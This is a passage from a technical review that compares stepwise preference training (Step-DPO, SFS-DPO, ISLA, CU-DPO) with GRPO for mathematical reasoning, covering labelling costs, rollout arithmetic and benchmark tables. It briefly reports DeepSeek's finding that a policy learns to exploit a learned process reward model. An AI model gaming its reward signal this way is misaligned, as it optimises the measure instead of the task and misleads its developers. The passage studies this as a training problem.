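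A judge model replaces the annotator, and it need not be stronger than the model being trained. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), the model scores its own candidate steps. DPO then trains it on the best and worst candidates that follow the same prefix, and the updated model repeats the process. This avoids paying for an outside judge, but errors the model cannot recognise end up in its labels.

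Tree search spreads its computation over several pairs. Xie and colleagues used five iterations per step, so a six-step problem would take about 30 iterations and yield up to six pairs, one for each depth.

Labels take the least work to produce when they come from inserted errors. *PORT*'s script runs in almost no time, although it needs written solutions to corrupt. Step-Controlled DPO has to sample continuations until one fails, which takes five attempts on average if one in five fails.

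With a proof checker, the amount of computation needed to make pairs depends on what the label means. BFS-Prover collects illegal tactics from searches it already runs. CuDIP's labels also estimate how useful a legal tactic is. To make them, CuDIP runs ten tree searches for each of 32 tactics in each of 2,000 proof states, or 640,000 searches per round.

### The rollout bill

Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to a problem, each with six steps, and then continues eight times from the end of every step. This takes

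$$32 \times 6 \times 8 = 1{,}536$$

continuations, in addition to the 32 solutions. For 10,000 problems, the total is about 15 million. Eight is the number of rollouts that Wang and colleagues used in *Math-Shepherd*, and 32 is the number of solutions that Xu and colleagues used for Full-Step-DPO.

Continuations are shorter than complete solutions, so their number overstates the cost. A continuation from step 1 has five more steps to write, one from step 5 has a single step, and after step 6 there is nothing left to write. If all steps are equally long, the rollouts for one solution contain 8 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 120 steps, or 20 times as much text as the solution itself. For $K$ steps and $N$ rollouts per step, the ratio is

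$$\frac{N(K-1)}{2}$$

A solution with 60 steps would need rollouts totalling 236 times its own length. The total text grows with the square of the number of steps, so the method takes a lot of compute for models that reason at length.

Math-Shepherd's hard estimate depends only on whether any continuation succeeds, so a program can skip the remaining rollouts after the first success. At a step with a value of 0.5, this takes two continuations on average instead of eight, but a step where none succeed still takes all eight.

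Xu and colleagues run no rollouts at all, because they label every step by the solution's final answer. Collecting the labelled solutions for their process reward model (PRM) took 8.5 A100-hours (hours on one Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor), or a little over an hour on the team's eight-A100 server. By the arithmetic above, eight rollouts per step would have increased this about 21-fold, to roughly 180 A100-hours.

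The more compute-intensive settings that the team tried changed accuracy by only about one point. However, the 8.5 hours cover only the data for the PRM, not training the PRM, building and scoring the preference pairs, or training the policy.

Xu and colleagues also compared their PRM with Math-Shepherd's, using each to choose among eight solutions from MetaMath-Mistral-7B:

| Selection among eight solutions | GSM8K | MATH |
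|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81.3% | 32.4% |
| Math-Shepherd's PRM | 82.4% | 32.6% |
| Xu and colleagues' PRM | 84.3% | 33.2% |

The cheaper labels did at least as well here, although the two PRMs also differ in their underlying models and training problems. Accuracy on GSM8K was usually lower when the PRM chose which steps to keep while a solution was being written than when it chose among finished solutions. Xu and colleagues suspect that the PRM cannot reliably tell good early steps from bad ones. Labelling stepwise pairs depends on this ability, so the cheaper labelling method may be less suitable for making pairs than the selection tests suggest.

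### Three meanings of "data-efficient"

A method can be efficient because it needs few pairs, few distinct problems or little computation. A method that needs less of one can need more of another.

Lai and colleagues call Step-DPO data-efficient because about 10,000 pairs and fewer than 500 updates were enough to improve their largest models. Their comparison with whole-answer DPO, at 5,000 pairs each, is evidence of how useful each pair is, but the pair count leaves out most of the work of making the pairs.

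The team had DeepSeekMath write solutions to a large set of problems and kept 374,000 with the right answer. They used 299,000 of these for fine-tuning and drew on the rest, along with part of AQuA, for the Step-DPO data. For the models above 30 billion parameters, fine-tuning made two passes over its data and Step-DPO made four over its pairs. Counting repeats, that is 598,000 solutions and about 43,000 pairs. The pair count excludes GPT-4's search for errors and the 20 continuations that the released scripts draw from each prefix.

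Step-DPO doesn't strictly need this particular fine-tuning, since it also improved other developers' models. But those models had already had extensive training.

The eightfold saving reported by Setlur and colleagues is in synthetic problems and does not include rollouts. With eight wrong solutions per problem, six steps in each and five continuations per step, per-step DPO needs 240 continuations per problem, but it saves seven further problems with solutions by GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro. This is worthwhile when new problems are scarce or no stronger model is available to write them. Otherwise, whether it is worthwhile depends on the price of the stronger model.

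Xu and colleagues greatly reduced the computation needed for one part of the process, producing data for the PRM. When Xie and colleagues compared whole methods at similar computing budgets, step pairs had a clear advantage over whole-answer DPO on CommonsenseQA but not in mathematics. An advantage at equal numbers of pairs can therefore disappear when the comparison includes the computation used to make them.

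### Continuous-Utility DPO

*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* proposes to save data by using more informative labels. Its method, CU-DPO, compares complete solutions. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, scores each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence instead of marking it right or wrong.

The training set is very small, with 450 problems from three collections of advanced mathematics. The team prompted a model to solve each problem in eight ways, such as working backwards or checking every result, which gave 3,600 solutions. They then made two sets of pairs:

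- 3,150 pairs compare the best of the eight solutions with each of the other seven, to teach the model which approach suits a problem.
- 2,680 pairs are meant to compare two solutions that use the same approach, to teach the model to carry it out well.

For the second set, the model also rewrote 1,247 low-scoring solutions, which took about 2,868 extra generations. But 74% of the pairs in this set contain two original solutions, and the model wrote only one original per approach, so these pairs must compare different approaches.

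CU-DPO needed a total of about 6,500 generations for 5,830 pairs, or 1.1 per pair. The Step-DPO baseline in the same paper took its labels from a PRM trained with eight completions per step. Even with one six-step solution per problem, training that PRM would take 21,600 completions. The paper does not compare the computing time needed to prepare the two methods. It compares the computation needed to run the finished models, which answer a question once, with majority voting over eight samples, which takes eight times as much.

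The scores below are for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with 150 test problems from each collection.

| Training | DeepMath | HARDMath2 | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 42.1% | 38.5% |
| Step-DPO | 66.8% | 44.3% | 40.1% |
| CU-DPO | 69.8% | 48.7% | 44.2% |
| CU-DPO, then Step-DPO | 71.9% | 51.2% | 46.3% |

CU-DPO solved about five to seven more problems per test than Step-DPO, and it was also ahead on the other six models. But the Step-DPO baseline started from one solution per problem, so it probably had a few hundred pairs at most, far fewer than CU-DPO or the original Step-DPO. The combined method did best, which may be due as much to the extra training as to any difference in what models learn from the two methods.

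Some of the reported numbers are also inconsistent. The untrained model's scores come from a single deterministic run, but one of them, 64.2%, doesn't match any whole number of correct answers out of 150. The paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for CU-DPO's lead over ordinary DPO. With three training runs, however, its largest test statistic, 18.64, gives a p-value of about 0.003, above the paper's corrected threshold of 0.0024.

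The efficiency claim rests on a theorem that gives continuous scores about a 24-fold advantage over binary comparisons when each problem has eight solutions. The theorem counts one score as one sample and assumes the binary comparisons are chosen at random. According to the paper, choosing them cleverly would greatly reduce the number needed.

The practical saving is much smaller, at about 6%. CU-DPO used 5,830 pairs, and comparing all eight solutions with each other would have produced 12,600. But right-or-wrong labels cannot rank two correct or two wrong solutions, so by the paper's estimate ordinary DPO would use only about 6,200 pairs. When trained on a quarter of the second set, CU-DPO was slightly worse than ordinary DPO at predicting held-out preferences, and it did better only with half the data or more.

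### Better labels or more of them

Eight rollouts are enough to find a serious mistake. In the baker's solution, the value falls from 0.6 to 0.1 at the faulty line, a drop of about 2.5 standard errors. Smaller differences take many more rollouts to detect. Separating a step with a value of 0.75 from one with a value of 0.65 by two standard errors would take about 170 rollouts for each step, 20 times as many.

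Collecting more pairs is often a better use of compute than labelling them more accurately. If wrong labels cancel correct ones, raising the share of correct labels from 80% to 95% helps as much as collecting 50% more pairs. If the more accurate labels take four times as many rollouts, collecting the extra pairs takes less compute. This agrees with Self-Explore, which gained nothing from using 32 rollouts per step instead of four.

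This reasoning applies only to random errors. If a judge consistently marks an unusual but valid step as an error, more pairs will reinforce that mistake in the model. Rollouts are also biased in favour of faulty steps from which the model recovers.

In the CU-DPO experiments, Qwen2.5-7B scored the same solutions five times, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.087. If two solutions truly differ by 0.1, scoring each once would put them in the wrong order about 21% of the time. In the second set, the scores in 43% of the pairs differed by less than 0.15, so many of those labels may be wrong. Four other models of similar size agreed with Qwen on the order of about nine in ten pairs. This agreement is reassuring about random error, but it doesn't rule out mistakes that all the judges share.

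Judges have become much better at locating errors since Lai and colleagues used GPT-4. Whether a judge also takes less computation than rollouts depends on the length of the solution. For a six-step solution with 50 tokens per step, eight rollouts per step produce 6,000 tokens. Computation per token is roughly proportional to model size, so generating 6,000 tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model takes about as much computation as generating 600 with a 70-billion-parameter judge. A judge that reasons before answering could easily write more than 600 tokens.

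With 60 steps, the rollouts grow to about 708,000 tokens, equivalent to 70,800 from the larger model. The judge reads only 3,000 tokens and probably needs far fewer than 70,800 in total to find the error. Unlike rollouts, it can also work on problems where no program can check the final answer.

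## Comparison with reinforcement learning on final answers

Every stepwise method needs some way to find out which steps are good, but reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the usual way to train reasoning models since 2025, does not. The model answers each question many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful answers more likely and failed ones less likely.

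### A group of eight answers

Earlier work often used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), according to *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how well an unfinished answer will turn out. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, which removes that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question, and an answer's advantage is the number of standard deviations by which its reward lies above or below the group's average. LeanListener later applied GRPO to single proof tactics.

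A verifiable reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model solves the baker's problem eight times and gets 150 dollars three times. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.484, so each right answer has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The rarer result always gets more weight:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
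|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. In a failed solution, it therefore penalises the three correct opening lines as much as the faulty line 4, as whole-answer DPO does.

However, comparing solutions within a group does assign some credit to individual steps. The group's advantages add up to zero, so if all eight solutions open with "there are 60 rolls", the pushes on that line cancel: 3 × 1.29 − 5 × 0.77 ≈ 0. If the faulty line 4 appears in three of the wrong solutions and none of the right ones, it receives a total push of −2.3. Real solutions differ in wording and length, so the cancellation is only approximate, and separating good steps from bad ones takes many answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that developers often run GRPO with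 far more samples per prompt than other algorithms, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the rest of its group.

GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set ratio in the direction its advantage favours, that token stops contributing to the gradient. Most versions add a KL penalty for diverging from a reference model, though some recent work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves it out.

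### How DeepSeek-R1 changed the field

In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described training with GRPO at a much larger scale. DeepSeek started from a base model without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. For mathematics, it rewarded only correct final answers and the required format. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, so the 10,400 updates used about 5.3 million answers. The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. During training, its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being taught to by example.

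R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, the team added rounds of fine-tuning, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned reward models for general questions. The reward for mathematics still came from checking the final answer.

Reinforcement learning on final answers worked less well on small models. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. A later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Qwen's instruction-tuned version. Imitating a stronger model was more effective. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on AIME after large-scale reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was fine-tuned on R1's solutions instead. Most research on stepwise preferences uses models of about 7 billion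 parameters, and at that size imitation may be a stronger alternative to stepwise methods than reinforcement learning is.

In Anand and colleagues' literature sample, the number of papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning rose from 8 in 2024 to 20 in 2025.

Models can now solve much harder mathematical problems than those used to test Step-DPO. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that its finished model scored 97.3% on MATH-500 and 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, and by late 2026 OpenAI's models were proving open conjectures such as the local smoothing conjecture. The leading laboratories do not fully disclose their training methods, so it is unclear how much step-level feedback contributed to the later results, if any.

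### Why DeepSeek dropped step rewards

DeepSeek's earlier paper *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version of GRPO in which a process reward model (PRM) scores every step. The algorithm normalises the scores across the group, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, this version outperformed the outcome version on two benchmarks. Both versions used learned reward models, so the experiment did not compare step rewards with rewards from a program that checks answers.

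This form of step reward is also less precise than it sounds. Suppose the normalised scores for the baker's faulty solution are +0.5 for each of the first three lines, −1.5 for line 4, and −1 for each of the last two:

| Line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (wrong) | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage | −2.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 | −3.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |

Line 4 gets the most blame, but the correct line 3 gets almost as much because the bad steps come after it.

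In *DeepSeek-R1*, the team gives three reasons for abandoning PRMs:

- It is hard to define what counts as a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling does not scale.
- The policy learns to exploit a learned PRM, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates the process.

The team still found PRMs useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation.

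They also tried Monte Carlo tree search, training the policy and a value model on the answers it found. Text offers far more possible continuations than a chess position, so they capped the number of branches at each node, which could leave the search stuck on mediocre solutions. The search also depended on the value model, which was hard to train well enough for the cycle of search and training to keep improving.

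The report describes both failures without giving scores, and the team cautions that they don't prove the methods can't work. The first two objections to PRMs apply fully to Step-DPO, but it avoids the third because its policy never trains against a reward model.

### Does outcome supervision need more data?

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied the question mathematically in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*. In their setting, every step earns a reward, and the learner observes each reward under process supervision but only the sum under outcome supervision. Their method finds step rewards whose sums best match the observed totals, then passes these estimates to an algorithm designed for process supervision.

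Theorem 1 limits the error this introduces. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected reward of a policy and $\hat J(\pi)$ is its expected reward under the fitted step rewards, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded solutions and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of candidate reward functions. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. The theorem makes four assumptions:

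- The solutions are independent samples from one fixed policy.
- The true step reward is among the candidates in $\mathcal{R}$.
- The outcome is the sum of the step rewards.
- The data cover the steps that the new policy takes. $C(\pi)$ is the largest factor by which the new policy takes any step in any situation more often than the old one did.

For a given error, the bound requires a number of solutions proportional to $H^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Doubling the number of steps therefore multiplies the requirement by eight. This growth is steep but not exponential, which is why Jia and colleagues call outcome supervision no harder statistically than process supervision, up to polynomial factors. They conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

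The coverage assumption is a serious limitation for language models. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so data on that position apply to all of them. A language model's state is the entire text so far, so two different texts never lead to the same state. If the new policy makes each of 20 steps in some solution twice as likely, $C(\pi)$ is at least $2^{20}$, or about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps becomes coverage of whole solutions when a model writes token by token, which brings back the exponential growth that the theorem was meant to avoid.

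The assumption about sums also excludes some of the most useful step labels. If two errors in the baker's solution cancel, the answer earns full reward, but a human annotator would mark two bad steps. Those labels do not add up to the outcome reward. They contain information that the outcome lacks, and the theorem does not measure how useful that information is.

GRPO also collects new answers as the policy changes, whereas the theorem covers only a fixed dataset. Jia and colleagues leave the online case to future work. The theorem rules out the claim that outcome labels always need exponentially more data, but it doesn't show that GRPO learns as fast as a method with good step labels.

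Step labels also cost more to collect. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives the example of a legal compliance assistant that reasons in 12 steps. Process supervision needs 12 labels per chain, while outcome supervision needs one. A comparison at equal numbers of solutions does not account for this difference.

### Values can mislead where advantages do not

Jia and colleagues also prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as step rewards without changing which policy is best, but that step values cannot. Suppose a model can open a problem in two ways. The routine opening leads to the right answer 60% of the time, whatever the model writes next. The unusual opening has a value of 0.1 because the model usually gets the next step wrong, but one particular next step always leads to the right answer.

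If the reward for each step is its value, the routine path earns 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the unusual path earns at most 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model learns to take the routine path, which succeeds only 60% of the time. If the reward is instead each step's advantage, the rewards along a path add up to the outcome minus the initial chance of success, which correctly favours the unusual path.

Stepwise pairs only partly solve this problem. In a pair that compares the two openings, the routine one would be marked as preferred, 0.6 to 0.1, and training would make the better path rarer. The label changes only if the model first learns the right next step and new rollouts then raise the value of the unusual opening. This is another reason to refresh the pairs during training.

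### When every answer is wrong

A stronger practical argument for step-level feedback is that GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. On hard problems, this is the usual result. The table gives the chance that a group contains at least one right answer:

| Model's chance of success per answer | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 99.9% |
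| 1% | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy but not the chance that at least one of several answers was right. Training made the model answer correctly more often on problems it could already sometimes solve, but did not enable it to solve new ones. The team suspected that its simple method of sampling answers was partly responsible.

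A PRM can rank failed answers by how far they got before the first error, which provides a signal where the answer check gives none. Starting from a correct prefix also helps, because a model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts may succeed often from halfway through. But methods that build stepwise pairs by sampling can also get no signal from a problem if every sample fails. For example, Step-DPO's scripts drop a problem when none of 20 continuations succeeds.

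Several projects have brought step signals into online training. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur and colleagues, 2024) trained a model to estimate advantages and used the estimates as step rewards for reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues' result on advantages gives this approach some theoretical support. Tree-GRPO obtains step comparisons from branching attempts, using only final answers as rewards. S²R (Ma and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a model to check its own work and then applies reinforcement learning with rewards for both outcomes and process. These systems add step feedback to answer checks, which shows that the two can be combined.

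### Chains that correct themselves

Step-DPO assumes that a failed solution is correct up to a certain step and invalid from that step on. Solutions from reasoning models trained on final answers often don't fit this pattern. In one example from *DeepSeek-R1*, an intermediate version of R1-Zero began solving an equation with nested square roots by squaring both sides and rearranging the result. It then stopped, wrote "Wait, wait" and started again from the original equation.

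Suppose such a model prices the buns at 2 dollars in line 4, corrects the price to 3 dollars in line 5, and gets 120 dollars in line 6. It then makes a mistake in the last subtraction and answers 160 instead of 150. A judge looking for the first wrong step stops at line 4. Step-DPO would penalise an error that the model had already corrected, and discard both the correction and the subtraction mistake that caused the wrong answer. If the model had subtracted correctly, Step-DPO would have ignored the solution because its answer was right.

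PRM labels can have the same fault. Uesato and colleagues counted every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, so a step that repaired the mistake would be too.

Rollouts work better in this case. If the model usually recovers from the wrong price, the step value might fall only from 0.60 to 0.55 at line 4, and then to almost zero at the final mistake. The advantage is therefore most negative at the step that caused the failure. But rollouts take a lot of compute for long chains, and many passages in such chains don't fit any label, such as a guess that the model tries out and rejects.

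### SFS-DPO: preferring the correction

*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) adapts Step-DPO to chains that contain errors. Its method, SFS-DPO (Self-Fix Step-DPO), has two stages. The first is ordinary Step-DPO on the original pairs. The second puts the wrong step into the prefix and teaches the model what to do next:

| Part of the pair | Baker's problem |
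|---|---|
| Prefix | The problem, lines 1 to 3 and the faulty line 4 |
| Preferred text | A phrase of doubt, then the correct line 4 with 120 dollars |
| Rejected text | Line 5 of the failed solution, which adds 120 and 80 |

Step-DPO leaves out line 5 because it follows correctly from the error. SFS-DPO penalises it because the model should have gone back instead of continuing. SFS-DPO uses 8,416 such pairs, made from the Step-DPO dataset without sampling new text. A variant, SFS-DPO-R, inserts GPT-4o's explanation of the error before the corrected step.

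The paper describes both stages as reinforcement learning, but both apply a DPO-type loss to fixed pairs, and no online training follows. The MATH scores for seven models were:

| Starting model | Before training | Step-DPO | SFS-DPO | SFS-DPO-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath-7B-SFT | 51.7% | 51.8% | 52.2% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9% | 55.3% | 55.6% | 55.4% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 55.7% | 57.1% | 58.6% | 59.1% |
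| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 50.4% | 51.8% | 51.0% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% | 73.4% | 73.5% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 78.8% | 79.3% | 79.2% | 79.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 85.0% |

On average, SFS-DPO scored 0.2 points higher than Step-DPO, and SFS-DPO-R scored 0.5 points higher. Both trained for four more passes than the baseline, on the additional pairs. Gains were larger on OCWCourses, where SFS-DPO averaged 2.5 points more than Step-DPO, or about seven of 272 problems. The table also provides another independent test of Step-DPO, which raised all seven MATH scores by 0.1 to 1.4 points. Qwen2-7B-Instruct gained 1.4 points, far less than the 5.6 reported in Lai and colleagues' repository.

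The team tested whether the leads over Step-DPO were statistically significant, which is rare in this field, but some of the significance results are hard to believe. On GSM8K, Qwen2-7B-SFT scored 87.6% with Step-DPO and 88.0% with SFS-DPO-R, a lead of five or six problems. For that lead to be significant, the two models could differ in correctness on at most about eight of the 1,319 problems, which would be surprisingly few after the extra training.

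The ablation supports the order of the stages more clearly. It varied what came before the correction stage for two Qwen2-7B models:

| Initial training | SFT model: MATH | SFT model: GSM8K | Instruct model: MATH | Instruct model: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | 55.6% | 87.9% | 58.6% | 86.6% |
| None | 53.1% | 87.3% | 53.1% | 85.6% |
| None, with both kinds of pairs mixed | 53.3% | 84.1% | 56.9% | 86.4% |
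| "Standard RL" | 53.3% | 83.6% | 55.7% | 86.4% |

Without the first stage, correction training left both models slightly worse on MATH than before any training. The row for "standard RL" is weak evidence about GRPO, because the paper also calls its own DPO losses "reinforcement learning".

With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFS-DPO solved more MATH problems than S²R (51.0% against 48.7%), although it had a lower self-correction rate (28.8% against 46.5%) and flagged fewer of its wrong steps (33.2% against 54.6%). The untrained model scored 50.4%, so S²R lowered its accuracy. S²R normally includes online reinforcement learning, but the paper groups it with fine-tuning baselines, so it is unclear whether this comparison included that stage.

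### ISLA: choosing steps by an information measure

In *Beyond Step Pruning*, Zhao, Min and colleagues (2026) concentrate on problems where sampling fails. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer each question in the Step-DPO dataset 16 times, and it solved about 76% of the questions at least half the time. Qwen2.5-7B is stronger than the models the dataset was made for, but the result shows how quickly a fixed set of problems becomes too easy.

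The ISLA method uses problems that the model failed in all eight attempts, together with existing worked solutions. For each step, the prefix is the worked solution so far, the preferred item is the solution's next step, and the rejected item is the next step the model writes. The model can therefore learn from problems that would usually give GRPO no signal. However, ISLA doesn't check that the model's step is wrong. *PORT* had the same flaw when it used a weak model's steps as rejected items, and accuracy fell.

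ISLA then scores each step of the worked solution and keeps only the highest-scoring ones:

$$\text{Score}(s_i) = \big[\text{Acc}(s_{1:i}) - \text{Acc}(s_{1:i-1})\big] \times \big(-\overline{\log p}(s_i)\big)$$

The first factor is how much the step raises the model's accuracy when it finishes the solution. The second is the step's average negative log-probability per token, which is higher for steps the model is less likely to generate. A cap limits the influence of extremely unlikely steps, which are often noise. A step that raises accuracy from 10% to 50% and has an average log-probability of −0.8 scores 0.32. An equally helpful but more likely step, with an average log-probability of −0.1, scores only 0.04.

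The first factor is the step's advantage, though Zhao and colleagues present it as an estimate of information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the final answer. The two can differ, since a step that raises accuracy from 40% to 60% has a positive advantage but doesn't change the uncertainty about whether the answer will be right.

The main experiment averaged scores over six mathematics tests:

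| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 48.6% |
| Whole-answer DPO | 44.5% | 52.5% |
| All steps | 45.5% | 53.7% |
| 12% of the data, chosen at random | 42.6% | 52.0% |
| 12%, least likely steps | 44.8% | 52.9% |
| 12%, largest gain in accuracy | 45.0% | 54.2% |
| 12%, full ISLA score | 46.1% | 55.0% |

ISLA scored 3.0 to 3.5 points higher than a random selection of the same size, so the choice of steps matters. Most of the benefit comes from the accuracy gain, and choosing unlikely steps alone did worse than using all steps. Selecting steps with two existing PRMs gave 53.8% and 54.1% on the 7-billion-parameter model.

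ISLA's lead over training on all steps is less certain. For the larger model, the lead is 1.3 points, and one of those points comes from Minerva Math alone, where ISLA solved about 16 more of the 272 problems. On MATH-500, ISLA scored 67.6%, below the 68.0% for training on all steps.

The 12% figure also covers only the text of the preferred steps used in training. To score each step, including those it discards, ISLA must have the model finish the solution several times from before and after that step. Total computation could easily be higher than for training on everything.

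### The missing comparison

Neither SFS-DPO nor ISLA has a GRPO baseline, and the R1 report has no stepwise DPO baseline. LeanListener comes closest to a direct comparison of stepwise DPO with GRPO, but it changed the reward along with the algorithm and did not match the compute budgets.

The published scores don't allow a fair comparison of the methods because the scale of training differs so much. Drawing 20 continuations for each of Step-DPO's 10,795 pairs would produce at most 216,000. *DeepSeekMath* used about 144,000 questions with 64 answers each, so a single pass would take about 9.2 million answers. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million answers, each of which could be tens of thousands of tokens long.

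A fair test would train the same model on the same problems with both methods, count all the computation for sampling, judging and training, and refresh the step pairs as the model changes. In *DeepSeekMath*, fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model worked about as well early in training as using answers from the starting model, and clearly better later. Comparing GRPO with a fixed set of step pairs would therefore not separate the effect of giving feedback on answers instead of steps from the effect of using newer data.
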